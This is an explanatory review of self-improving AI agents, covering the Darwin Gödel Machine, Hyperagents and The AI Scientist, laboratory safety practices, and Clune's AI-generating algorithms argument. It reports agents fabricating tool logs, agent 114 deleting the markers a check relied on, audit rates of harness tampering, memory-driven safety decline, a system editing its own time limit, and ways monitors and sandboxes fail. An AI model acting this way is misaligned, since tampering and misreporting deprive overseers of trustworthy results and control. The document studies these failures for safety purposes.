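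Sakana AI counts the false log as reward hacking, but the log could not directly raise the agent's score because the benchmark uses its own tests. The false log looks more like a language model's error than a loophole found by selection.

The second failure came when the researchers tried to fix the first by rerunning the system with a new score that rewarded agents for not fabricating tool use. On each of three SWE-bench tasks, an agent earned one point if its logs contained no fabricated tool use, and a second if it also used tools in every call to Claude. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

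To detect fake tool calls, the agent's code added special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If Claude's own text contained the markers, Claude was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

In the reported run of 150 iterations, agent 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the test. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried remedies such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. The second removed the markers that the check relied on, so the check detected nothing wrong even though the underlying problem remained.

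The paper describes one run and identifies one agent that removed the markers, so readers cannot calculate how often this happened. Sakana AI writes that it happened "in some cases". Zhang and colleagues add that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the checking code, but give no rates. The researchers caught the problem because the archive recorded every change to the code along each lineage; ranking by score alone would have put agent 114 first.

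Agent 114 altered the evidence that the checking code examined, not the code itself. The evidence was in a part of the program that the agent could edit. GenProg's programs had similarly deleted the files of correct answers and left the scoring code alone.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn an agent's logs into a proposed change. This works for programming because an agent that gets better at the benchmark also gets better at editing itself, which would not be true of an agent that got better at writing poetry.

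In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can modify both the task agent and itself. The system still keeps an archive.

On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers also tested them on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median scores from five runs, on tasks the agents had not seen:

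| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The advantage over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant. The starting agent's score of zero is also misleading, because its answers about papers were in the wrong format and got no credit regardless of content. Part of the early improvement came from learning the format.

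In the robot task, the agents practiced by writing rewards for walking forward. The test was to write a reward that would raise the robot's torso as high as possible. A robot can do fairly well by standing tall, but jumping takes it higher. The hand-adapted agents often wrote rewards that left the robot standing, while the hyperagents' rewards almost always made it jump. Krčah's first score for jumping similarly rewarded tall towers that never moved.

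### Learning to improve

To test whether the meta agents had learned something general, the researchers moved them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They measured improvement over 50 attempts:

imp@50 = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

The meta agent stays fixed during this measurement, so the result measures how well it already improves other agents. The original meta agent had a median imp@50 of 0.0. Hyperagents evolved on paper decisions and robot rewards reached 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent.

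The evolved meta agents added ways to track scores and keep notes between iterations. According to one note, a recent version had accepted 94 percent of papers because an earlier correction had gone too far. The next change made the criteria stricter.

The contrast between 0.630 and 0.0 still needs some care, partly because the starting agent again scored zero due to its output format. When the original hyperagent modified itself for 200 iterations on the grading task without any transfer, it reached 0.610. Starting from transferred hyperagents gave 0.640, which was not significantly different. Earlier experience therefore seems to have provided a head start, but there is little evidence that it raised the final score.

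Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. Progress leveled off within a few hundred iterations. They also counted iterations rather than computation, and an evolved agent can make more model calls per iteration than its ancestors did.

### What hyperagents could not edit

The researchers kept the evaluator, the tasks, the language model and the number of iterations fixed, partly to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation. In the main experiments, they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. It gives each agent a weight of

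1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − m))) × 1 / (1 + c)

where s is the agent's score, m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and c is its number of working offspring. Suppose m is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores only 0.3 but has no offspring gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick it.

In a preliminary experiment, hyperagents could also edit this selection rule. They began with random selection and soon developed rules that balanced choosing high-scoring agents with choosing rarely tried ones, including versions of the upper confidence bound method. Their median test score, averaged over paper decisions and robot rewards, was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the handwritten rule. None of the differences was significant.

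Letting agents choose the parents creates a new risk. An agent could favor its own descendants regardless of their scores, and so spread without being better at anything. The fixed evaluator would still record low scores, but they would no longer decide which agents reproduced.

### An audit of the published runs

Because the developers released their logs and code, other researchers could look for gaming that the original papers had not reported. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to inspect the changes in each iteration. They define tampering broadly, as an edit that makes an agent appear better without improving it, or that breaks requirements such as access limits and accurate record-keeping. One example is an edit that saves a perfect score in place of the measured accuracy.

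The auditing model flagged 63.1 percent of iterations of the Darwin Gödel Machine and 73.6 percent of those in Hyperagents. Rates for three other systems ranged from 18.3 to 84.6 percent. The flagged changes often survived in the lineage of the best agent.

These rates are probably too uncertain to take literally. Wang and colleagues tested the auditing model by planting edits in real code changes. The model detected 74.9 percent of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits. An iteration can contain many edits, and if ten are harmless and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.937^10, or about 48 percent. But the planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering, so ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms.

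The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers had found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in its agents. The audit does not necessarily contradict that finding, since its definition also covers careless record-keeping. Someone would have to check the flagged edits by hand to find out how many raised a score unfairly.

### Agents that become less safe

An agent can become less safe without tampering with anything. *Your Agent May Misevolve* examined agents that retrained their models, added to their memories, made new tools or reorganized their workflows. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* focused on memory. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful requests or completed unsafe actions. The figures for the retrained agent come from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

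| What changed | Safety test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer-use agent retrained on tasks chosen from its own failures | Unsafe actions on a computer | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| A coding agent stored strategies from three rounds of software repairs | Requests for harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| A system reorganized its steps to score better on coding tasks | Requests for harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% |
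| GPT-4o gained memories of harmless web tasks | Harmful requests in a browser | 37% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained the same kind of memories | Harmful requests in a browser | 17% | 23% |

The coding agent with stored strategies refused 99.4 percent of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4 percent afterwards. Telling it to treat its memories as reference material and make its own decisions raised its refusal rate to 66.9 percent.

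The reorganized system had learned to generate three answers and then combine them or choose among them. This helped with programming, but the final step tended to favor detailed answers. When the request was for malicious software, a more detailed answer could also be more harmful.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* found that the content of memories reduced safety, not merely the length they added to the prompt. GPT-4o carried out 51 percent of harmful browser requests when it had memories from a version of the experiment that kept adding new ones, and 38 percent when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The memories mostly described how to complete tasks and seldom when to refuse.

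A single event can also change an agent's behavior. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed around round 60 of 100. This is specification gaming through memory, because the ratings reflected customer satisfaction but not the cost to the business.

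*SEABench* compared agents that had modified themselves with otherwise identical agents that had not. In its final set of 720 tests, the modified agents failed 316 and the unmodified ones failed none. The researchers had searched for tests that only the modified agents would fail, so the result shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. Across all the candidate tests, the modified agents failed 32 percent and the unmodified ones 24 percent. This comparison is fairer, although it still includes only tests produced during that search.

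Agents that changed their tools failed more often than those that changed their memories or instructions. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed private information only when asked to, although it should have done so by default. A monitor that read the agents' written reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71 percent) but only about 55 percent of those involving tools. The reasoning could look harmless even when the tool's code was faulty.

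### Whether a fixed evaluator prevents cheating

There is some evidence that an evaluator outside the agent's control helps. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI. Its agents improve programs using scores they can see, but the system uses separate, hidden scores to decide which agents to keep. In an eight-day run, it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The final agent matched or beat Weco's own hand-built agent on four other benchmarks.

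The researchers then gave the agents a different kind of task, writing code for graphics chips, and measured how often they gamed the visible score. The rate fell from 55 percent for the first agent to 32 percent for an evolved one, compared with 39 percent for the hand-built agent, even though gaming was not part of the selection rule. One explanation is that agents that relied on misleading visible scores did badly on the hidden ones. To confirm this, researchers would need a matching run that selected agents by their visible scores.

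*Your Agent May Misevolve* and similar studies show that keeping the evaluator fixed does not keep agents safe if it measures only their performance. Their coding agents became less safe even though they had not changed the tests that guided their improvement. Those tests measured success at programming, so an agent's score did not fall when it became more willing to write malicious code.

The checking code also needs reliable input. In the marker experiment, the hidden checking code stayed fixed, but agent 114 got a perfect score by changing what the code received. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions written into its harness, and keeps all its safeguards in parts that the agent cannot modify. For the same reason, the markers would have been safer in a separate program that recorded every tool call.

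Keeping an evaluator fixed for too long causes other problems. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that agents can exhaust a benchmark or learn the biases of a model that judges them. Its system therefore lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but a new evaluator must first pass a check against known correct results that the evaluators do not control.

Many safety properties have no such set of correct results. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* treats it as an open question whether a self-improving system can stay safe without any human input to its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

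## Safety practices in open-endedness laboratories up to December 2026

Developers of self-modifying agents and automated researchers keep the evaluator fixed, run generated code in sandboxes, restrict its network access, limit its running time and record what it does. Most information about these precautions comes from the developers. Outsiders can check precautions that leave public evidence, such as code and logs, but they have to trust developers' statements that people supervised a run.

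The AI Scientist, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents have many developers in common. Jeff Clune worked on all three. Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Robert Lange worked on the first two, and Jenny Zhang was a lead author of the last two. Similar safeguards in these projects may therefore reflect one group's habits more than a standard across the field.

### Safeguards compared

The table shows what the developers report. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes two versions of The AI Scientist. The first builds on code a person supplies, and the second writes its own code from the start.

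| Safeguard | The AI Scientist | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Minimal in 2024 | Sandbox using Docker | Docker containers with a restricted workspace |
| Network access | Literature searches; the second version can also download datasets | Limited | No general access, but agents can install common software packages |
| Time and memory limits | Two hours per experiment in the first version, one hour in the second | Time and resource limits | Time, memory and computing limits |
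| Parts the system cannot edit | In 2024 it could edit even its own time limit | Language model, archive rules and parent selection | Language model, evaluator, tasks, number of iterations and, in the main experiments, parent selection |
| Held-out tests | Blind review of three papers at a workshop | A second benchmark that the search never used | Separate tasks used only for the final test |
| Logs and lineage | Code, errors and results of each experiment | Every code change and its ancestry | Prompts, tool calls, code changes, failures and scores |
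| Human review | People selected papers and checked their code | People monitored the changes, but scoring was automatic | "Human oversight" throughout |
| Failures disclosed | Runaway processes, edited time limits and errors in the submitted papers | Invented logs and removed markers | Badly biased decisions about papers |

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve limits its language model to returning a change to a program, and a separate evaluator runs the result. The evaluator is still exposed to the programs it runs, as it was in FunSearch.

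### Isolation

A sandbox protects a computer from a program running on it. Both self-modifying systems used Docker, which runs each program in a container with its own files and a restricted view of the machine. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape. A virtual machine, such as the one GenProg's developers used in 2010, runs a separate operating system, which adds another barrier.

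Neither barrier protects the files inside it. A sandbox also gives no protection against a program once somebody takes it out, so it matters that Zhang and colleagues did not use the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents for real software work.

When other people run the published version, its safety depends on their setup. Zhang and colleagues warn on the code's release page that it executes untrusted programs written by a language model. They consider openly malicious actions highly unlikely with the models and settings they used, but write that the code "may still behave destructively", a risk that anyone who uses it accepts.

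The installation instructions suggest adding the user's account to the Docker group if Docker gives a permission error. This common setting can weaken isolation because it in effect gives the account administrator powers over the machine. Agents inside the containers do not get those powers, but generated code would if it accidentally ran outside a container under the same account.

### Network access

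Cutting off the network stops a program from attacking other computers, sending data out or looking up answers, but few of these systems can work without any connection. Zhang and colleagues write that hyperagents had "no general external network access", but they could install common Linux and Python packages from a local copy of the usual repositories. They also relied on language models run by outside companies, so requests to those models had to leave the machine. Developers have to secure each of these routes separately.

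The AI Scientist needs more access because it searches for earlier research. In 2024 its developers recommended blocking the internet except for Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers. The system that Yamada and colleagues describe in 2026 can also search the web to check whether an idea is new, and its second version writes code that downloads datasets from the website Hugging Face. These connections make the system more capable at research, but they also add to what a sandbox has to control.

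Isolation can also cover only part of a system. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), language model agents write programs to test hypotheses about algorithms. The programs cannot use the network, read or write files, or make requests to the operating system, and they can import only numerical libraries and parts of Python's standard library. But the agents themselves have optional tools for searching the web and reading pages, so an agent can find a known answer online and write it into a program.

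Network restrictions can fail even at a large AI company. OpenAI paused work in autumn 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, as the company described that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. One incident cannot show how often containment fails, and this one did not involve an evolved agent in a Docker container, but it is a good reason not to rely on a sandbox alone. Researchers can reduce the damage from a failure by keeping passwords and private data off the machine and making sure they can stop a run quickly.

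### Time and computing limits

Time limits stop programs that would never finish, and memory limits stop programs from using up the machine's memory. Both work only if the program cannot change them, and in 2024 The AI Scientist could change its time limit.

A limit on each run does not necessarily keep the total small. The first version of The AI Scientist plans up to five experiments and can try to repair each one up to four times. If all five runs of every experiment used their full two hours, a single paper would take

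5 experiments × 5 runs × 2 hours = 50 hours

The developers would need a separate limit on the whole project to prevent this. Time limits also do little to stop actions that take only a moment, such as deleting a file or sending a message.

### Parts the agents cannot edit

An agent that cannot edit its evaluator cannot rewrite its own score, but it can still tamper with what the evaluator measures, as agent 114 did. It is also not completely clear what agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could edit. In their main discussion of safety, Zhang and colleagues write that agents could modify their own Python code, but their ethics statement gives the permitted scope as the agent's code "and evaluation harnesses", meaning the software that runs the tests. This may only be loose wording, but the difference matters because an agent that can edit part of its own test is much harder to trust.

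Developers gave different reasons for keeping parts of their systems fixed. For Hyperagents, they cite safety, preventing gaming and comparing runs fairly. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, they kept the archive rules and the method for choosing parents fixed because evolving them might have required exponentially more computation. These fixed rules limited what agents could do, but cheaper or faster computing would remove the stated reason for the limit.

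The developers of both projects hope to let agents edit more. Zhang and colleagues propose letting agents change the search process and the evaluation rules, then the environment the agents run in, and eventually the hardware. The environment includes the sandbox, and an agent that could freely edit the sandbox could remove its own time limits and network restrictions. The plan would therefore eventually give up several of the safeguards in the table. The researchers make progress conditional on sufficient attention to safety and note that every real system has some fixed boundary.

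Researchers could preserve a boundary by making a small part of the system permanently uneditable and able to inspect and stop the rest. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring this but did not build it. The uneditable part would need reliable information about what the other parts were doing, or an agent could mislead it too.

### Hidden tests

Hidden tests show whether an improvement carries over to tasks that agents could not practice on. In the main hyperagent experiments, the agents never saw the final test tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that this prevents direct leakage of the test but "does not eliminate gaming of the training proxy". The training proxy is the score that guides the search. An agent that games this score can become a parent many times before anybody runs the hidden test, and its descendants may fill much of the archive by then.

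A gap between the practice score and the hidden score does not by itself prove gaming. On the programming benchmark Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 14.0 to 34.0 percent on the tasks used in the search, and from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full benchmark, which consists mostly of tasks they had not seen. The final gap was 7.3 points, but the starting agent already had a gap of 5.6 points before any selection, so most of the difference probably comes from easier practice tasks.

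Choosing parents by their scores on hidden tasks, as Weco AI did, makes gaming the visible score less rewarding. But over many rounds, selection can favor agents that happen to suit the hidden tasks, so the researchers need another set of tasks for the final measurement. A hidden programming test also does not measure safety.

### Logs and human review

People discovered the removed markers and the AI CUDA Engineer's exploit through logs and saved code, though such records don't prevent failures. They are the strongest evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of the conditions the agents ran under. A log of commands can show that an agent tried to reach a website and failed, but to confirm that every other route was closed, an outsider would have to inspect the machine's settings or repeat the experiment with the same setup.

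"Human oversight" can mean anything from approving every change to reading a summary afterwards. Sakana AI writes that all of the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes and tests took place "under human supervision", while the research paper by Zhang and colleagues says the system evaluated proposed changes without human intervention. Both can be true if people watched the run and examined the code but nobody had to approve a new agent before it was tested or became a parent.

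That arrangement was manageable at the speed of the 2025 experiments. A run on SWE-bench produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, or roughly six a day. A system a hundred times faster would produce about 570 a day, and reading the changes at ten minutes each would take 95 hours of work every day. Zhang and colleagues warn that systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that today's safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible".

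Careful human review finds problems that a sandbox cannot. Yamada and colleagues, developers of The AI Scientist, examined three of its papers and the code behind them. One paper, about recognizing crop pests in photographs, was presented as a study of training on several datasets together, but the code trained a separate model on each dataset. They found that an earlier attempt had combined the datasets correctly but failed to run, so the system used simpler code that worked. The paper also gave one training setting as 0.0001 when the code used 0.01. The team scored the paper 3 out of 10 by workshop standards.

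Researchers cannot rely on a system to find such errors in its own work. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, an outside evaluation of the original version, concluded that the system could not critically assess its results and failed to notice flaws in its methods. The second version adds more automatic checks, including a model that examines graphs for missing labels and misleading displays, but the pest paper still passed them.

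### Sending AI-written papers to a workshop

The most formal precautions in this field concerned the people who would read AI-written papers. In 2025, before sending such work to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one team obtained permission from the conference's leaders and the workshop's organizers, as well as approval from the research ethics board of the University of British Columbia.

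The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including the three AI-generated ones. The organizers told reviewers that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. Before submitting the three papers, the researchers had decided to withdraw them after review, whatever the result. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it, and the researchers withdrew it as planned.

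Yamada and colleagues gave up a publication to avoid setting a precedent. They wanted the research community to agree first on how authors should disclose fully automated research and how reviewers should judge it. They were also concerned that such systems could overwhelm reviewers, inflate people's publication records or reuse others' ideas without credit. The withdrawal kept an AI-written paper out of the workshop's record, but the reviewers had already spent time on it. The code for both versions is public, so other people can still produce papers and submit them without asking permission.

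The experiment is also weaker evidence of scientific ability than "passed peer review" suggests. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. People chose the three papers from a larger number after checking that they suited the topic, that the code ran and matched the idea, and that the formatting was correct. The team judged one paper good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

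University ethics boards exist to protect people who take part in research. The Darwin Gödel Machine involved no human subjects, so Zhang and colleagues did not need a board's approval to run agents that rewrote their own code. The workshop experiment needed approval because it involved human reviewers. University ethics review can therefore be strict about how researchers treat reviewers without checking whether a sandbox is secure.

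### Community standards

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper states that the work followed ICLR's Code of Ethics and describes the sandboxes, monitoring and release plans. A conference can ask researchers to explain such precautions, but it receives the explanation only after the experiment is over. A rule meant to prevent accidents would need to apply before the run begins, when a university, company or funder has more influence than a conference.

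The older artificial life custom of confining evolving programs is voluntary, and reporting failures also depends heavily on individual researchers. Of the 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected, 16 were new accounts from the scientists involved, and many of the details might never have been published if nobody had asked for them. The team has set up a public repository where researchers can submit further cases. It focuses on surprises that arose while people were working on something else, and mostly leaves out tests designed to tempt a model into deception or blackmail. A voluntary repository cannot provide the same coverage as reporting in aviation and medicine, where the law requires some kinds of accident to be reported, but it can help laboratories avoid mistakes that others have already made.

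### From university research to companies

Much of this work began in universities or in partnerships with them, and some of the researchers now work at companies. Dharna and colleagues list Clune and Cong Lu as current employees or members of Recursive, a company Clune co-founded with the AI researcher Tim Rocktäschel. Zhang developed Hyperagents during an internship at Meta, which hosts the project's public code and logs.

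The move matters because a university can provide an outside check. The University of British Columbia reviewed the workshop experiment and Clune's connections with Sakana AI and Google DeepMind, which had no part in the project. A company working without a university partner may have no comparable review. Good practice on a single published project, such as releasing the Hyperagents logs, also does not commit a company to the same practice in all its work, including work it never publishes.

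In June 2026, Sakana AI opened its Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in Tokyo, which aims to build AI that improves the process of developing AI. The company writes that over two years it has seen three kinds of failure: searches that drift away from the conditions they were designed for, changes that pass benchmarks but fail in real use, and agents that find shortcuts around their restrictions. It calls these the central engineering problem of the field. According to Riethmüller's *AIs that program themselves*, the company has promised to publish openly, including negative results, and to build "verifiable safety mechanisms" into its self-improving systems.

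Outsiders can partly check Sakana's promise to publish failures, but they will not see which ones the company leaves out. Its promise of verifiable mechanisms is harder to judge without knowing what the mechanisms must prevent, who will verify them and whether Sakana would stop a project that failed the check.

The lab's plans will also place greater demands on its safeguards. Sakana AI wants future agents to write, test and verify the code of their underlying models, code that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not change. An agent that verifies its own work can hide its mistakes unless something outside its control repeats the tests. The company also hopes to make self-improvement cheap enough for countries and institutions without enormous data centers. If it succeeds, many more organizations will need sandboxes, reviewers and people who can interpret the logs.

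In November 2026 Sakana AI (2026) announced a Security Research Group, separate from its commercial business, to study cyber defense and AI safety. Much of the group's work concerns flaws in ordinary software. One of its questions is how to check an automatic repair against criteria "the automation itself cannot rewrite" and undo it quickly if something goes wrong. This question applies equally well to self-modifying agents. Researchers can already restore an earlier version of an agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. Undoing an agent's actions outside the sandbox, such as sending an email or changing somebody else's computer, is much harder.

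## AI-generating algorithms as a route to general AI, 2019–2026

Years before companies such as Recursive and Sakana AI set out to build self-improving AI, Clune (2019) argued in *AI-GAs* that an algorithm might invent general AI sooner than people could build it by hand. General AI here means AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter. Clune called the usual approach the manual path, in which researchers discover the parts of an intelligent machine one by one and then have to work out how to combine them.

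Clune listed more than 50 such parts, from memory systems to methods of exploration, and doubted that anyone knew how many were still missing. The most ambitious attempts had combined about six to thirteen. The parts interact, so a version of one part that works well with some parts may fail with others. Just 20 candidates give about a million possible selections, not counting the different ways to connect them.

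The case for an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, rests on three premises:

1. Learned components eventually replace hand-designed ones.
2. Evolution, a simple algorithm, has already produced general intelligence.
3. Over the long run, simple methods gain the most from growing computing power.

Clune concluded that an AI-GA would probably reach general AI first, but was very unsure of this and wanted researchers to pursue both paths.

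### The three pillars

An AI-GA would have to automate three jobs, which Clune calls pillars. One is designing a neural network's architecture, meaning how its parts are arranged. A search program can try many architectures and keep those that learn best. By 2019, architectures found this way had beaten human designs on two standard image-recognition tests.

Another pillar is meta-learning, which means inventing the learning algorithm itself. An outer loop trains a network on many tasks and rewards it for learning each new one quickly. Some methods keep an ordinary learning rule and look for starting settings that let the network learn a new task in a few steps. Others use a network with memory and freeze its settings during each task, so it has to store what it learns in its activity. Clune compares the outer loop to evolution and the network to an animal that learns during its life. The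 outer loop can be slow and wasteful, as evolution was, and still produce a fast learner.

The remaining pillar, which Clune considered the hardest and least studied, is generating the environments in which agents learn. In meta-learning, a person still chooses the tasks, whereas an AI-GA would invent them, put them in a useful order and define success in each. If researchers already have a target task, they can direct the generator toward it. Clune's group did this with Generative Teaching Networks, which create training data for another network. A student network learned to recognize handwritten digits four times faster from the generated images than from real ones, although the generated images were unrecognizable to people.

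Clune expected that optimizing for a fixed target would fail to produce general AI. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intelligence, and even a perfect measure could mislead the search or give it no guidance early on. In Stanley and Lehman's example, which Clune borrows, a search that starts with bacteria and selects for IQ scores would learn nothing, because every early candidate would fail the test completely. Clune therefore preferred an open-ended search like POET, which keeps adding new problems along with agents that can solve them.

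Such a search needs a rule for choosing which environments to keep. Clune suggested favoring those in which an experienced agent learns faster than a beginner but still has something to learn. For example, if a beginner needs 100 hours of practice to master an environment and an agent trained elsewhere needs 40, the environment qualifies. It does not qualify if the trained agent also needs 100 hours, because the earlier training didn't help, or if the agent succeeds immediately, because it had nothing to learn. Clune offered this rule as a starting point for experiments and did not expect it to work without changes.

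The outer loop of an AI-GA can use evolution or another optimization method. An AI-GA also does not have to be open-ended, since one designed to pass a particular test of intelligence could stop once it succeeded.

### Learned parts and computing power

Computer vision is Clune's best example of learned components replacing hand-designed ones. Programmers first wrote vision systems by hand. Later they designed only the features, such as edge detectors, and trained an algorithm to use them. From about 2012 they trained whole systems from data, which worked better and suited more tasks.

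In the same history, however, people stayed involved by moving to different work. Once they no longer designed features, they designed networks and training methods and collected images. Clune expects algorithms to take over those jobs too, but they have been slow to take over the design of architectures. Human researchers designed the transformer, the network behind most large language models, in 2017, and it remained the standard choice for years after Clune's essay.

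The premise also includes no timeline. Clune accepted that hand-built systems would be more useful in the near to middle term. If one of them reached general AI during that period, it would get there first, even if a fully learned system could later have surpassed it.

Clune took his premise about computing power from Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, who argued that simple methods able to use massive computation tend to outperform other methods. The premise has held up well. Large language models, for example, learn mainly by predicting text, and they improved greatly as companies gave them more data and computation.

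But this success did not especially favor AI-GAs. The premise favors any simple method that can make good use of the available computation, and text prediction was such a method in 2019. Clune acknowledged that AI-GAs needed far more computation than anyone had, which gave the manual path an advantage.

### What evolution proves

Clune describes the AI-GA approach as "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution produced the human mind. This is convincing as a claim about possibility, since evolution is an unintelligent process and intelligence therefore does not require an intelligent designer.

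It is much harder to infer how often such a process succeeds. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) considers that human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or might require so much luck that it evolves on only one planet in 10^1000. In both cases, every intelligent species would find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet, because nobody lives on the other planets to observe the failure. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

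The effect matters for an AI-GA because simulated evolution might need many attempts to produce intelligence. If one planet in a thousand produces intelligence, doing so on a computer would take, on average, a thousand times as much computation as simulating one planet's history.

How seriously to take this depends on an unresolved dispute about what people can infer from their own existence. For example, if a million planets have life, one theory might imply that all of them produce an intelligent species, and an equally plausible theory that only one does. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers. If only intelligent beings count as observers, every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever theory is true, so people's own existence leaves the two theories equally plausible.

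Under the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is also evidence for theories with more observers. If each intelligent species has the same population, the first theory has a million times as many observers, so the odds become a million to one in its favor. This would largely restore the evolutionary argument, but Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

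Even without the self-indication assumption, other facts about evolution can help show how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, in the ancestors of the observers. But octopuses separately evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, though their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. Getting from a primitive nervous system to animals like these was therefore probably not extraordinarily hard.

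Luck could still have mattered before and after that stretch. Nervous systems evolved only once, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence, though humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche first. The brains of octopuses and crows might also work in ways that evolution could not easily have extended to human intelligence.

If intelligence required many very unlikely steps in a row, planets that produced it would usually do so close to the end of their habitable time. But Earth may stay habitable for about another billion years. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven such steps, only 21 percent of successful planets like Earth would have produced intelligence as early as Earth did. The model also suggests that at most one such step occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

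Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. Clune's premise is still a good reason to believe that an AI-GA is possible, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many attempts it would take to build one.

### The price of repeating evolution

A single attempt could already be far too expensive. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation animal nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans. ("TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to speed up economic growth dramatically.) Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

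10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second each = 10^41 operations

The multiplication is correct, and rounding accounts for only about a factor of two, but the inputs are much less certain. Shulman and Bostrom instead counted neurons, mostly in insects, and estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. Their stated inputs appear to give a lower end nearer 10^34, or about 3 × 10^41 operations over a year, which is close to Cotra's total. The upper end is ten billion times higher than this recalculated lower end.

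*A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) suggests that Cotra's total may be too low. Both estimates omit the computation needed to simulate the world outside the brain. Evolution took place in the physical world, while a computer has to simulate whatever its creatures see, touch and eat. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a useful environment must resemble nature closely, but if it did, the computation required could exceed any conceivable computing budget.

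Companies rarely publish how much computation they use for training. The long-term trend suggests about 10^27 operations for the largest runs of 2026.

| What the computation did | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| Trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, in 2019 | 10^23 |
| Ran one human brain from birth to age 32, by Cotra's estimate | 10^24 |
| Trained the largest AI models of 2026 | 10^27 |
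| Ran all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past | 10^41 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 10^14, or a hundred trillion. If the largest training runs grew tenfold every two years, they would take 28 years to close that gap.

Clune replies that researchers do not need to repeat evolution in full. An AI-GA would copy the principles that made evolution productive and leave out most of the work. Much of that work went into things like immune systems, and evolution kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and that luck often determined which animals survived. Researchers could use smaller populations and give them clearer tests.

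Such savings would have to reach a factor of 10^14 to make an AI-GA feasible in 2026. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether they would amount to 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten. With 5, an AI-GA would still need a billion times more computation than is feasible in 2026, while with 25 it would have been feasible long ago.

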